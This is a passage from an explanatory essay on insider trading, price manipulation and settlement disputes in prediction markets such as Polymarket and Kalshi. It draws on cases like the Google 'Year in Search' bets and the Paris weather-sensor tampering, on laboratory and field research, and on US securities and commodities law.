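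According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*, he first looked at the data in mid-October and began betting the next day. On November 27 he allegedly looked again and saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken the rapper Kendrick Lamar for first place. About three hours later he bet on d4vd at odds close to zero. Anyone trading on the October data would have had good reason to back Lamar, which would have pushed the price toward the wrong person.

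The November data were right but did little to improve the forecast. Squiffs reports in *Polymarket Users Suspect Insider Trading After Google Trend Markets Crown Surprise Winner* that d4vd's chance on Polymarket was still 0.2% on November 29, two days after the alleged bet. Because d4vd then won, that price had a squared error of 0.996, where the maximum is 1.

Most of the money went on other contracts. Lee (2026), in *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info*, quotes the largest bets from the complaint. Three of them were against the favourites for first place, and the profits can be worked out from the average prices:

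| Bet that this person would not come first | Stake | Average price of No | Approximate profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | $613,587 | 56 cents | $482,000 |
| Bianca Censori, a model | $937,688 | 85 cents | $165,000 |
| Donald Trump | $509,149 | 90 cents | $57,000 |

These bets made about $704,000, more than half of the total. They could have made the prices of the three favourites more accurate, but they didn't show who would win. When traders decide the Pope won't win, his share of the probability spreads over everyone else on the list, including dozens of people who also have no chance.

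The bets were also harder to notice than those on Machado because the account was not new (prosecutors date it to May 2024) and the bets were spread over seven weeks and about 25 contracts. Jindra and Golemac mention research on shares which found that when insiders hide their intentions, prices sometimes barely react or even move the wrong way.

Careful outsiders could have got part of the way without Google's data. Struct's *Will d4vd be the #1 searched person on Google this year?* reproduces the contract's rules, which pointed to the "Trending" section of Google's list. Trending lists usually favour names whose searches have jumped, which counts against someone like Trump, whom people look up every year. D4vd had also been in the news because of his suspected connection to a killing. (Prosecutors later charged him with murder, and he has pleaded not guilty.)

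*Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that on December 4 Google accidentally put the results online five or six hours early, then took them down. So some traders may have known the winner in the last hours simply from seeing the page.

On September 2, 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the criminal case, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), quoting a Wired report, says that the lawyers did not outright deny that he had used internal information. They argue that the bets were not swaps, as the defence does in the Van Dyke case. They also argue that American law does not cover a foreigner betting from Zurich on an offshore platform, and that the ranking had no commercial value to Google. In a separate civil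 case, the CFTC is seeking restitution, penalties and a trading ban.

According to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), prosecutors say Google gained users, press coverage and advertising by releasing the results all at once. If so, a market price that correctly pointed to d4vd in November would have made Google's announcement less valuable.

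### Smaller secrets

The other cases involve less money or less evidence.

- **Taylor Swift's engagement.** A Polymarket user called romanticpaul bought heavily in the days before Swift announced her engagement to the football player Travis Kelce, Mitts and Ofir report. The secret belonged to a couple and whoever they had told, not to a company or a government.
- **OpenAI's browser.** Another trader seemed to know when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would launch its web browser. An automated tool called Insider Finder, which one entrepreneur had built with some money from Polymarket, spotted the trades.
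- **MrBeast.** In February 2026, a video editor for MrBeast, a YouTube star, received a modest fine over trades on Kalshi. An editor knows what is in a video before viewers do.
- **The White House press secretary.** In October 2026, Kalshi was looking into a handful of small bets on Katie Zacharia, who did become the next press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026). The report relies on one unnamed person, and a few small bets that won may mean nothing.

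The OpenAI trades may be part of a pattern. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* describes how AI agents searched Polymarket's records and found accounts "oddly good at predicting OpenAI launch dates", at least one of which traded on nothing else. AlphaRaccoon had made more than $150,000 by predicting when Google would release Gemini 3.0. Because companies keep launching products, an employee could profit repeatedly.

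### Who could use an earlier answer?

A more accurate price helps people only if it changes what they do before the official announcement, which is unlikely for most of these contracts.

Probably no one needed to know in November that d4vd would top Google's list. Nine hours' notice of the Nobel winner would have let a newspaper prepare a profile of Machado and let the Venezuelan government plan a response. A magazine might have liked a few days' notice of the Swift engagement, mainly to publish the story before its rivals.

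The browser is the exception, because a few weeks' warning from the market price might have been valuable to competitors and investors. A competitor could have brought forward its own launch, and investors could have reconsidered what the competitor was worth. OpenAI would have wanted to keep the date secret for much the same reason, and the people who gain most from an early price are often the ones a secret's owner is trying to keep it from.

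People may also act on an early price that turns out to be wrong. At 70 cents, a newspaper that printed Machado's name overnight would have been taking a 30% risk of a humiliating correction. It would still have wanted confirmation from someone in Oslo, so the price would have been only a tip.

### Why a leak can move these prices so easily

Machado's price jumped because traders had little evidence with which to defend any particular price, since the committee had told the public nothing. In a market on inflation, by contrast, forecasters with models would be willing to bet against an unusual order.

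These contracts also have few traders. Even d4vd's contract, in one of Polymarket's most popular markets that autumn, had only 1,843, according to Struct. And because few people know the secret, an insider may not have to hurry to trade before others who know it. The alleged Google trader spread his bets over seven weeks, and d4vd's price stayed near zero. The Nobel buyers had only hours, and others may also have known the secret. The price moved at once.

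Placing a conspicuous bet to lure copiers should also work well here, because traders have no evidence to check it against. Anyone could try this next October, when traders will be watching for a sudden price rise the night before the announcement.

Nechepurenko makes a related point about prediction markets in general. They tend to gain public authority while trading is still thin and a single order can move the price a long way. A television programme that reports the odds on the next press secretary may be reporting the opinion of a few people with a few thousand dollars. (Some of these outcomes are also under the control of a single person, who could change the result to suit a bet.)

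### What did the bettors pay for?

One view, which follows from Macey and Enriques' argument that these markets are useful only for their prices, is that they worked as designed. By the early morning of October 10, anyone with an internet connection could see from the prices that Machado would probably win, which no newspaper had reported. Macey and Enriques want confidentiality rules to protect the owner of the secret, not the people on the other side of the bet, who had chosen to bet. Gergely Orosz, who writes about the software industry, commented after the Google results that an outsider in such a market is "probably giving free money to insiders".

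Mitts and Ofir see the profits as transfers from ordinary bettors to people with access to secrets. They call these transfers regressive and say that whether they are worth allowing depends on how much the public gains from the prices.

The $1.2 million probably overstates how much the Google trades cost other people. Someone determined to buy the Pope at 44 cents would have lost 44 cents per contract whoever was selling. Some of the insider's profit therefore came from people who would have lost the money anyway, at the expense of traders who would otherwise have sold to them. Some of those traders may have read the rules and worked out that the Pope was overpriced, in which case the insider took some of the reward for their research.

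The public got little in return. In the Google market, the eventual winner's implied chance was still 0.2% five days before the results. The Nobel market gave about nine hours' notice of a name that the committee was going to announce. These two cases better fit the view that insiders profited from information that was about to become public, although the Nobel trades did expose a security breach.

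Hanson's idea that the people who want a forecast should pay for it suggests a way to check whether a market's forecast is useful. A browser company might quietly sponsor a market on OpenAI's plans. It would be much harder to find a sponsor for a market on the year's most searched person, where bettors were mostly paying for entertainment.

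## What if traders can change the outcome, or the outcome is disputed?

Prosecutors accuse the Google engineer of knowing that d4vd would top the list, but nobody accuses him of putting d4vd there. A trader who can decide the result has a different advantage from one who only knows it, and can make a good forecast wrong by changing the result. Other traders neither know nor control the result and only want to move the price. Researchers have studied this last group the most, because anyone can do the same with a few dollars.

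### Traders who only push the price

Suppose someone with no inside knowledge wants headlines about hot dogs getting more expensive. She buys all 10,000 Yes contracts on offer in the Costco order book, at 31 to 40 cents, for $3,650. The chance of an increase is still 30%, so the contracts are worth about $3,000 and she expects to lose $650. If the price is then 45 cents, anyone who sells Yes to the next buyer expects to make 15 cents a contract. Her losses reward other people for pushing the price back down, unless she can sell to people copying her trades before they notice it is too high.

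In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested in a laboratory whether traders who wanted a high price would make a market less accurate. The traders bought and sold an asset worth 0, 40 or 100, and each had a private clue that ruled out one of the wrong values. When the true value was 40, some traders knew that it was not 0 and others that it was not 100, so they could learn the value only through trading. The experimenters offered some traders a bonus for a high price. Those traders bid more, but the others compensated by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market was no less accurate.

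Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, added a manipulator to Kyle's model. She wants the market to end up at a target price, and how much she minds a miss grows with the square of the distance. The other traders don't know her target. On average it has no effect on the price, because the market makers allow for any push they expect. If they know that a campaign tends to buy 1,000 contracts, they subtract 1,000 from the day's orders before they set the price.

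The unpredictable part of a manipulator's trading works like noise, which makes research more profitable. In the earlier example, nobody would spend $400 on research until the random orders had a standard deviation of 1,600 contracts. If the standard deviation is 1,000 for ordinary bettors' orders and 1,250 for the manipulator's unpredictable orders, the combined figure (the square root of the sum of their squares) reaches 1,600. Somebody then buys the research, and the average squared error halves. This calculation is rough because it treats her orders as pure noise, but it shows how a manipulator can make a price more accurate. This happens only if there is research to be done and somebody can pay for it.

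Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied attempts to manipulate prices in real election markets. On Wall Street, where people bet on presidential elections from 1880 to 1944, party operatives openly tried to raise their own candidate's price. On the Iowa market in 2000, the researchers themselves placed 15 uninformed bets in two linked markets. They also studied an attack on the exchange TradeSports. Prices mostly returned close to their earlier levels soon afterwards.

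An experiment with fifteen bets is small, and in the historical cases nobody knows how the price would have moved without the attack. The economist Colin Camerer made a cleaner comparison in a study of racetrack betting. He bet on randomly chosen horses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later, and his effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

### When the push lasts

In the largest experiment, however, other traders did not fully correct manipulated prices. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets in 817 markets on Manifold, where users traded in a currency they could at the time convert only into donations to charity. They chose at random whether to push each price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 or leave it alone. This opened a 10-point gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down, which a full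 correction would have closed.

After a week it was still 7.5 points, after 30 days 6.9, and after 60 days 5.6. Busier markets recovered faster, as did markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site where traders could look up an independent estimate:

| Kind of market | Gap after a week | Gap in the other markets |
|---|---|---|
| More trading in the last 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
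| More traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points |

Some of these differences could be due to chance, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. But a clear gap remained in every group the researchers examined.

The pushes lasted partly because correcting them paid little. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets where a 5-point push would have cost more than about $2. On Manifold, a trader who reversed a $2 push in a market at 50 cents could expect to make about 10 cents. Most large contracts on Kalshi or Polymarket offer far more than that. Small ones may not, and real money alone doesn't ensure that traders fully correct a push. In a follow-up with 110 markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, the researchers spent an average of $15.72 to move each price by 4 points. Other traders again reversed only part of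 the push in the six days before Manifold shut those markets down.

The other reason is that traders learn from prices. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who kept to their own opinions reversed about 40% of a push, while traders who took the price as their only evidence reversed none of it. When a price moves 5 points, traders might think somebody knows something. Their trust in price moves helps an insider's information spread through a market, but it also means a meaningless bet can still affect the price two months later.

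Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the effect of a much larger push would have been less lasting because it would have looked implausible. That may be true when the manipulator trades once and leaves, but it is less reassuring when she keeps buying because the headline is worth more to her than the bet. Suppose a candidate's true chance is 40% and a supporter buys 20 million contracts at an average of 45 cents to hold the price near 50 cents. The expected loss is $1 million, which a rich supporter might consider cheap for weeks of reports that the race is level.

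Something similar may have happened on Intrade in 2012. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, analyzed the exchange's presidential market trade by trade. One trader accounted for about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks and lost close to $4 million. It is unclear from the trades whether this person wanted better headlines for Romney, was hedging, or believed Romney would win. The French trader who correctly bet on Trump in 2024 looked much the same from outside.

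Laboratory evidence also suggests that manipulators' budgets matter. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found that well-funded traders whose only aim was manipulation could ruin a market's ability to pool information and mislead the people who relied on its forecasts. Porter had also worked on the reassuring 2006 experiment, so the results probably differ because of how much the manipulators could spend and how much they wanted to.

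People who rely on market prices can also lose by being too suspicious of them. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, reports an experiment in which managers used market prices to choose policies. When manipulators were in the market, the managers made too little use of the information in the prices. They also trusted the prices less and chose worse policies when they thought there might be manipulators but there were none.

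### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

A manipulator who pushes the price away from the truth loses money when the contract pays out, unless she can also change the result that determines the payout.

Polymarket offers daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. In early April 2026 it settled them using one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On April 15 the station recorded 18.8°C in the late afternoon, and the temperature then began to fall. That evening the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), while the humidity dropped abruptly. No other station in the area recorded the spike. A similar jump of 4°C had occurred on the evening of April 6.

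One Polymarket user made a profit of $21,398 by betting $119 that 18°C would not be the day's highest reading. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that the bet was 20 times the user's typical stake, and that the account disappeared after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* reports that another user, whose account was less than a month old, had won nearly $14,000 on April 6 by betting $735 on 21°C. Traders bet about $1.4 million on the two days' contracts, and each day's total was more than twice the usual amount.

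Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. In late April the police were still investigating, and neither they nor court officials would answer questions. Online forum users suggested that someone had used a hairdryer or a lighter. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly, said that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough to cause it. None of these reports identifies who did it or establishes that the winners knew about it, and a person who regularly buys very cheap longshots will sometimes win one through somebody else's fraud.

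To make $21,398 from $119, the bettor must have paid about half a cent a contract, so traders put the chance that 18°C would stand as the day's high at more than 99%. That forecast was right about the temperature in Paris. Its squared error was close to zero if the outcome is the weather, and about 0.99 if the outcome is what the contract paid. After the spike, the price moved to match the payout, which made it a wrong forecast of the weather.

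Studies of accuracy treat the payout as the truth because they have no other way to score thousands of markets. They would therefore record that evening's best forecast as one of Polymarket's worst, and count anyone who bet on the temperature produced by the hairdryer as well informed. One market among hundreds of thousands makes almost no difference to an average, but traders who remember Paris may start to price in tampering. If they think somebody interferes with the sensor on 3 evenings in 100, a daily high that would otherwise be certain should trade at 97 cents instead of $1 to account for that risk.

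The damage outside the market could have been much worse than a few thousand lost dollars, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's readings for take-offs and landings and to choose runways. Hallali noticed the spike because his firm certifies the data for insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather meets set conditions. On April 19, Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget.

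### Contracts that one person can settle

Tampering with a sensor requires going to the airport, but on some contracts a person can decide the result by speaking. In October 2025, people were betting on which words Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and his colleagues would use on an earnings call. Armstrong read out the list of words at the end of the call. Traders holding Yes on words that had not yet come up won, at the expense of those who had correctly judged that the company had no reason to discuss them. The contracts were supposed to forecast what Coinbase would talk about, but their outcome depended on whether Armstrong had seen them.

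Macey and Enriques use the term "corruption-prone event contracts" for contracts whose payoff depends on something a market participant can materially influence, either directly or through people under their influence. A contract can meet this definition even if nobody intends to cheat. The danger grows as the contract's subject gets narrower. One player can hardly fix a team's record over a whole season, but a referee can decide the first penalty and a pitcher can decide whether his first pitch is a ball. A deliberate ball is hard to detect because pitchers throw balls all the time. In November 2025, federal prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches for bettors.

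Macey and Enriques compare corruption-prone contracts to life insurance taken out on a stranger, which has been unenforceable under English law since 1774 because the holder would gain from the stranger's death and lose nothing by it. They think exchanges should likewise decline to list most corruption-prone contracts.

Laws against misusing confidential information may not cover a referee who bets on his own decision, because his plans are his own and he has stolen nothing. But his bet harms the price more than the Google engineer's.

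An insider who only knows the outcome profits by moving the price toward it. A person who controls the outcome can choose it, and profits most per contract by choosing the one other traders think unlikely. Suppose traders are betting on whether Costco will raise the price of its hot dog, and Yes trades at 30 cents. The executive who sets that price makes 70 cents a contract if she buys Yes and raises it, and 30 cents if she buys No and leaves it alone. If Yes had traded at 5 cents because the company had no reason to raise the price, she would make 95 cents by raising it. Her gain from making the forecast wrong is larger when traders are more confident in it, even if they have good reason to be.

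She might not do it, because a price increase that annoys customers could cost Costco far more than she could win in a thin market, and she could lose her job. But people lose nothing by reading out a word or staying at home, so contracts about trivial acts like these are the most exposed to manipulation, although the stakes are usually small too.

The case of George Santos shows how a trader can both control an outcome and deceive others about it. Kalshi banned him for trading on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. The CFTC found that he traded the contract between February 12 and 25, 2026, while posting misleading messages about his plans to move the price in his favour. In July he agreed to give up $17,569.98 in profits, pay a $17,500 penalty and accept a three-year trading ban. Someone who only knew his plans would have made the price more accurate by trading on them,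 but Santos had a reason to first make it as wrong as possible.

Macey and Enriques think some contracts aren't dangerous even though a few people control the outcome. Twelve officials set American interest rates, but they are well insulated from outside pressure, and many businesses want to insure themselves against their decisions. Rigging a reality show would be easy to detect. A contract on a website failure or a power cut is worse than one on a celebrity's outfit, because causing the event would hurt other people. In 2003 the US government cancelled a planned market on Middle Eastern politics within days of its becoming public, after critics objected that terrorists could profit from attacks or place bets to mislead anyone watching the prices.

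### Pressing the people who write the record

Many contracts on wars and politics pay according to what credible news organisations report, rather than a sensor reading or an official list, so a journalist can settle a bet without knowing it exists. In spring 2026 an Israeli journalist said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem.

The rules for such contracts often depend on details that hardly matter to the newspaper's other readers. A contract might pay if a missile lands but not if it is shot down, so a bettor can gain or lose a lot of money depending on whether the newspaper reports that "a missile hit open ground" or "debris fell on open ground". Bettors who send a reporter evidence of an error help everyone, but those who threaten or plead until the wording changes do what the person at the airport apparently did, and the price would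 again predict the payout correctly.

Pressuring a reporter is harder to detect than heating a thermometer, because there is no second weather station to compare against. If a false sentence stays in the newspaper, it also misinforms many more people than ever looked at the contract. A reporter who gives in once can expect to be pressured again.

### Who decides what happened

Sometimes people agree on what happened but dispute whether it meets the contract's terms. In June 2025 Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, wore a black jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit in The Hague. Polymarket had a contract on whether he would wear a suit by the end of the month, with more than $200 million of recorded trading. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, but the contract resolved to No.

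Polymarket's offshore exchange did not make that decision itself. At the time, somebody proposed an outcome and put down a deposit, and the outcome stood if nobody challenged it within about two hours. If it was challenged repeatedly, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA voted on the question in proportion to the tokens they had committed. They kept their votes secret for about a day and then revealed them. Voters on the winning side earned a reward, and those who voted against it lost a small part of their tokens.

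The reward gives people with no stake in the contract a reason to read the rules and vote. It also gives them a reason to vote for the answer they expect others to choose, which is usually but not always the true one. When a question is clear, the expected and true answers match because voters expect each other to see the obvious answer, but there was no obvious answer in the black jacket dispute.

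Two such disputes concerned Venezuela. After the presidential election of July 2024, the electoral authority declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition published polling-station tallies showing a clear victory for its candidate, Edmundo González. Polymarket's rules named official Venezuelan information as the main source but also allowed for a consensus of credible reporting. The token holders resolved the market in favor of González. He probably did win the most votes, but Maduro remained in power until American forces seized him.

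The raid that removed him caused the second dispute. People had bet more than $10 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. The rules required an offensive intended to establish control over territory, and Polymarket announced that a mission to capture one man and leave did not qualify. A trader who knew the full plan of the raid and bought Yes would have lost their stake despite having accurate information.

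### Forecasting the judges

When the wording is open to argument, the price of a contract combines two forecasts:

price = *e* × *j* + (1 − *e*) × *k*

Here *e* is the chance that the event happens, *j* is the chance that the judges pay Yes if it does, and *k* is the chance that they pay Yes if it doesn't. With clear rules and honest judges, *j* is 1 and *k* is 0, so the price equals *e*.

Suppose that before the summit traders saw a 30% chance that Zelensky would appear in something like a suit, and a 60% chance that the voters would accept it as a suit if he did. The price should be 18 cents, and a reader who took that as the chance of him appearing in something like a suit would underestimate it by 12 points. Once the photographs are out, *e* is 1 and the price should be 60 cents. Nothing Zelensky does after that matters, so a fall to 20 cents would mean that traders had changed their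 minds about how the voters would decide.

When token holders vote on a disputed outcome, traders can profit from knowing how the vote will go. A large holder knows at least her own vote about a day before the public does, and employees who draft an official clarification know what it contains before it appears. Either could buy the winning side in advance, which would move the price toward the payout, as the trades in Kyle's model do. But the price change would give no new information about the underlying event, such as what someone wore or whether an invasion took place.

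Large token holders can influence the vote as well as predict it. In March 2025 a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States paid Yes although the two governments had signed nothing, and a single holder had cast about a quarter of the votes. In a simple majority vote, a holder with that share needs only about a third of the remaining votes to win. Requiring a larger majority makes it harder to push through a wrong answer but also easier to block a right one. A voter who also holds the contract has a financial stake in the result, and other traders can't easily tell because both the tokens and the contracts sit in pseudonymous accounts.

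Reading the rules carefully still matters. The traders who bought No when the Netflix executive said "Warner Brothers" didn't need contact with anyone who would settle the bet. Such traders make prices better forecasts of payouts, and an outsider who wants to know what a price means has to read the rules just as carefully. If a contract contains a vague word, a newspaper that reports its price as the chance of an invasion may be reporting the odds in a vote on what the word means.

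When an exchange settles its own contracts, as Kalshi does, its staff are the first to know how a disputed contract will pay. Kalshi has also had trouble with settlement. Macey and Enriques call its settlement of a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's Supreme Leader "extremely problematic." They put an employee who can choose which source settles a dispute in the same class as the referee and the chief executive.

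## Does it matter whether information was researched, leaked or stolen?

Of the five ways to know more than the market, only control of the event lets a trader make a good forecast wrong. The other four push the price toward the truth when the trader is right, and they do it in the same way. If an analyst, an investor with satellite photographs, an employee with the memo and a hacker who copied it each bought 6,000 Yes contracts on the Costco hot dog, the price would rise from 30 to 45 cents every time, because the other traders see the order and not the reason for it. (An analyst is usually less certain than someone holding the memo, so in practice she would probably buy less.)

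The source can still affect how accurate prices are later, because it affects who will bother to find things out.

### Stealing from a researcher

*Regulation of Trading in Prediction Markets* (Samuel, Leonard and colleagues, 2026) classifies the French trader who bet on Trump in 2024 as a legitimate researcher because he worked from election polls. A poll gives the market information nobody had before. Someone who copies the poll adds no information but takes part of the reward for producing it.

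In Kyle's model, a trader who knows whether a contract will pay out expects to make $500 if the ordinary bettors' orders have a standard deviation of 2,000 contracts. He would therefore pay $400 for a private poll that revealed the outcome, and his trading would reduce the average squared error of the price from 0.25 to 0.125.

Now suppose an employee of the polling firm trades on the result too. The two compete, and each expects to make

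(value × noise) ÷ (√*N* × (*N* + 1))

where *N* is the number of informed traders and the other two terms are the standard deviations from before, $0.50 and 2,000 contracts. One trader makes $500, but two make only $236 each. The price is better with both of them trading, at a squared error of 0.083. But the man who paid for the poll has lost $164, so he doesn't commission the next one. The employee then has nothing to copy, and the error goes back to 0.25. (The formula assumes that everyone knows how many informed traders there are, so the first theft, which takes him by surprise, would work out a little differently.)

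Most leaks are more like the Costco memo. Costco wrote it to run its business, not to trade on it, and will write the next one whether or not somebody bets. An employee's trade therefore doesn't make later prices less accurate, except through its effects on other traders. Samuel and colleagues conclude that trading on stolen information ultimately harms price discovery. This conclusion fits the poll much better than the memo. It should also apply when the information is taken from someone who would have published it, such as a news organisation or a firm that sells forecasts.

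### The property argument

The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Jonathan Macey argued more broadly in the early 1980s that a company's secrets are a kind of property and that trading on them without permission is like theft. As Macey and Enriques restate the argument, a company spends money to learn something, such as which other companies are cheap enough to buy. That information is valuable only briefly, and the opportunity is gone once an insider's trades have moved the price. A company that can't keep the benefit has less reason to do the research.

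The trades can also reveal the secret. In the 1960s Texas Gulf Sulphur found a huge ore deposit and began buying the land around it. Insiders who bought the company's shares risked alerting the landowners, who would then have asked for more money.

Costco could face a similar problem. Suppose it can spend $500,000 testing a higher hot dog price in a few cities. The result is worth $600,000 if rivals don't learn it before the announcement and $300,000 if they do. With a 10% chance of a leak, the test is worth $570,000 on average, so Costco runs it. A 40% chance lowers the average to $480,000, which is less than the test costs, so Costco doesn't run it.

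Costco could also run the test and tell fewer people the result, but a store manager who would have spotted a mistake in the result might then never see it. Or it could spend more on guarding the secret. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Markets Insider Trading a Wakeup Call for Companies* (2026) urges employers in every industry to set up compliance programmes for this kind of trading, an expense few of them had before.

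These losses are hard to estimate. Macey and Enriques don't measure them, and a rival who sees a hot dog contract rise to 45 cents learns only that somebody thinks an increase is more likely.

Basing the argument on damage to the owner is also difficult because lawful research can do the same damage. An investor who counts the cars outside a retailer's shops may reveal its sales to competitors, just as an employee who leaks the accounts may. Macey and Enriques would still protect the investor, which leaves the owner protected only against people who take the secret. In their view, a rule that required equal information would treat someone who had done years of research like someone who had broken into a colleague's filing cabinet, and would discourage research.

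If a secret is property, its owner can also let others use it. Costco could let its staff bet on the hot dog, perhaps because it wanted the forecast, and on this view the staff would do nothing wrong.

### Secrets with no commercial use

Macey and Enriques think the loss of incentive matters for only a small share of event contracts, mainly those on corporate events such as a merger between SpaceX and Tesla. Many of the best-known cases involve secrets that their owners never meant to profit from.

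The Norwegian Nobel Committee doesn't choose a winner in order to profit from knowing the name early. It will choose another next year however many people bet, so the argument about incentives hardly applies. Macey and Enriques treat the leak as a problem with how the committee protected its secret, not with the market. The leak could still harm the committee, which may have to spend more on security or become reluctant to consult outsiders.

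Macey and Enriques argue that the harm in the Texas Gulf Sulphur case has no real equivalent in most prediction markets, because nobody is quietly buying land and the market exists to produce the price signal. This seems wrong for military contracts. An army preparing a raid also depends on secrecy, and an air-defence commander who reads the market is in the same position as the landowners. JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense told The Cipher Brief that a soldier who bets before an operation is "effectively broadcasting classified foreknowledge". Macey and Enriques do allow an exception where disclosure would do extraordinary harm.

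Their main answer is that the soldier's wrongdoing has little to do with markets. He betrays the same trust whether he sells the plan to a foreign intelligence service, posts it online, tells a relative or bets on it. Governments already have laws against that. Israel's prosecutors charged the reservist and the civilian with security offences, bribery and obstruction of justice, without needing a market offence.

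Taylor Swift's engagement had no commercial purpose, yet a friend who used private knowledge of it to bet would have abused her trust. The wrong in all these cases is better described as a breach of trust than as a loss of property. That description doesn't fit a hacker, though, because nobody confided in him.

### A reason to steal

A thief who has copied a secret document needs someone to pay for it, but a buyer might distrust or report him, and the victim might refuse to pay for its return. Security Boulevard's *Hacking for Fun, Profit—and Now, Wagers* (2026) points out that a prediction market removes this problem, because the people who bet against him don't know they are paying for stolen information. He can also bet on secrets that nobody would have bought, such as next month's hot dog price.

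The size of the market limits that value. A thief who bought every Yes contract on offer in the Costco order book would pay $3,650 and make a profit of $6,350. If he puts the chance of being caught at 10% and would pay $100,000 to avoid it, he would need a profit of about $11,100 to break even, so the memo isn't worth stealing. If the market had three times as many contracts on offer at each price, he could make $19,050, and the theft would be worthwhile. Liquidity makes a price harder to manipulate, but it also raises the reward for theft. Subsidising a market, as Hanson proposes, raises that reward too.

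The incentive is worse when the contract is about the theft itself. If people can bet on whether a hospital will suffer a data breach, someone able to cause one can profit from doing so, and patients lose their privacy. A CFTC regulation forbids the exchanges the agency supervises from listing contracts that involve unlawful activity, but the agency does not supervise Polymarket's offshore exchange.

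### Have hackers used prediction markets?

There is little evidence that people have bet using hacked information. The strongest case is the suspected leak of the Nobel Peace Prize winner. The Nobel Institute considers a cyberattack the most likely explanation, but investigators never identified anyone. Prosecutors have also accused people of betting on secrets about Maduro's capture, Israeli operations and Google's search rankings, but they allege that all of these people had access to the secrets through their work.

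Security Boulevard's examples don't fill the gap. Most come from the stock market, including the newswire thefts and a $90 million scheme based on stolen earnings reports, which led to a conviction in 2023. Its prediction market example is a Polymarket contract on whether whoever robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit would return at least half of the money by a certain date. The thief could have decided the outcome, but there is no evidence that he traded the contract.

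Some people seem to trade on hacks before the public hears of them. Andy Naranjo and Svetlana Petrova studied companies that disclosed data breaches between 2005 and 2018. They found that purchases of put options, which pay when a share price falls, increased before the disclosures, and more so at companies with weak compliance controls (Petrova, 2021, *First the Cyberattack Hits. Then the Insider Trading*). The buyers could have been hackers, employees or people whom employees had told.

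The early trading became less common after October 2009, which Petrova attributes to greater public attention to data breaches. Worry about the financial crisis was also fading by then, which could have reduced demand for this kind of insurance. If Petrova is right, closer scrutiny can deter such trading even when the authorities rarely catch anyone.

The lack of proven hacking cases on prediction markets is only weak evidence that hackers stay away, because a hacker's account would look much like an employee's and screens for suspicious trades can't tell them apart. Still, a skilled thief can usually make more money by trading shares, where the newswire traders made more than $100 million, according to the SEC.

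### Where American law draws the line

The US Supreme Court rejected a general duty to share information in 1980. An employee of a financial printer had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents that passed through his office, and bought their shares. The Court ruled that his silence was not fraud because he owed the sellers no duty to speak.

In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court accepted a different theory, misappropriation. O'Hagan was a lawyer who had traded shares on confidential client information. He owed nothing to the people who sold to him, but he had deceived his firm and its client by secretly using the information for himself. Oddly, as the Court acknowledged, if he had told them beforehand that he was going to trade, he would have deceived nobody and would not have violated Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. He might still have breached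 a duty of loyalty under state law.

Most event contracts are probably not securities, as Mitts and Ofir explain, so the law on shares doesn't apply to them directly. The CFTC's equivalent is Rule 180.1, which it adopted in 2011 and modelled on the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. When the CFTC consulted on the rule, an association of oil marketers and grocers in West Virginia wanted a ban on all trading on inside information, while the exchange operator CME Group wanted the agency to leave out the misappropriation theory.

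The CFTC declined to forbid trading on "lawfully obtained material nonpublic information", noting that people in derivatives markets have long been free to do it. A grain merchant, for example, has to be able to hedge using what she knows about her own orders. But a trader may break the agency's rule if using the information breaches an existing duty, or if somebody obtained it through fraud or deception. The agency doesn't have to show that the trade moved the price. Since 2015 it has used the rule against employees who traded commodities on their employers' secrets, and its case against the Google engineer is of the same kind.

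The rule covers event contracts only if they count as swaps or another instrument it lists. In October 2026, prosecutors in the Van Dyke case maintained that the Maduro contracts are swaps, despite rulings by two appeals courts (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*).

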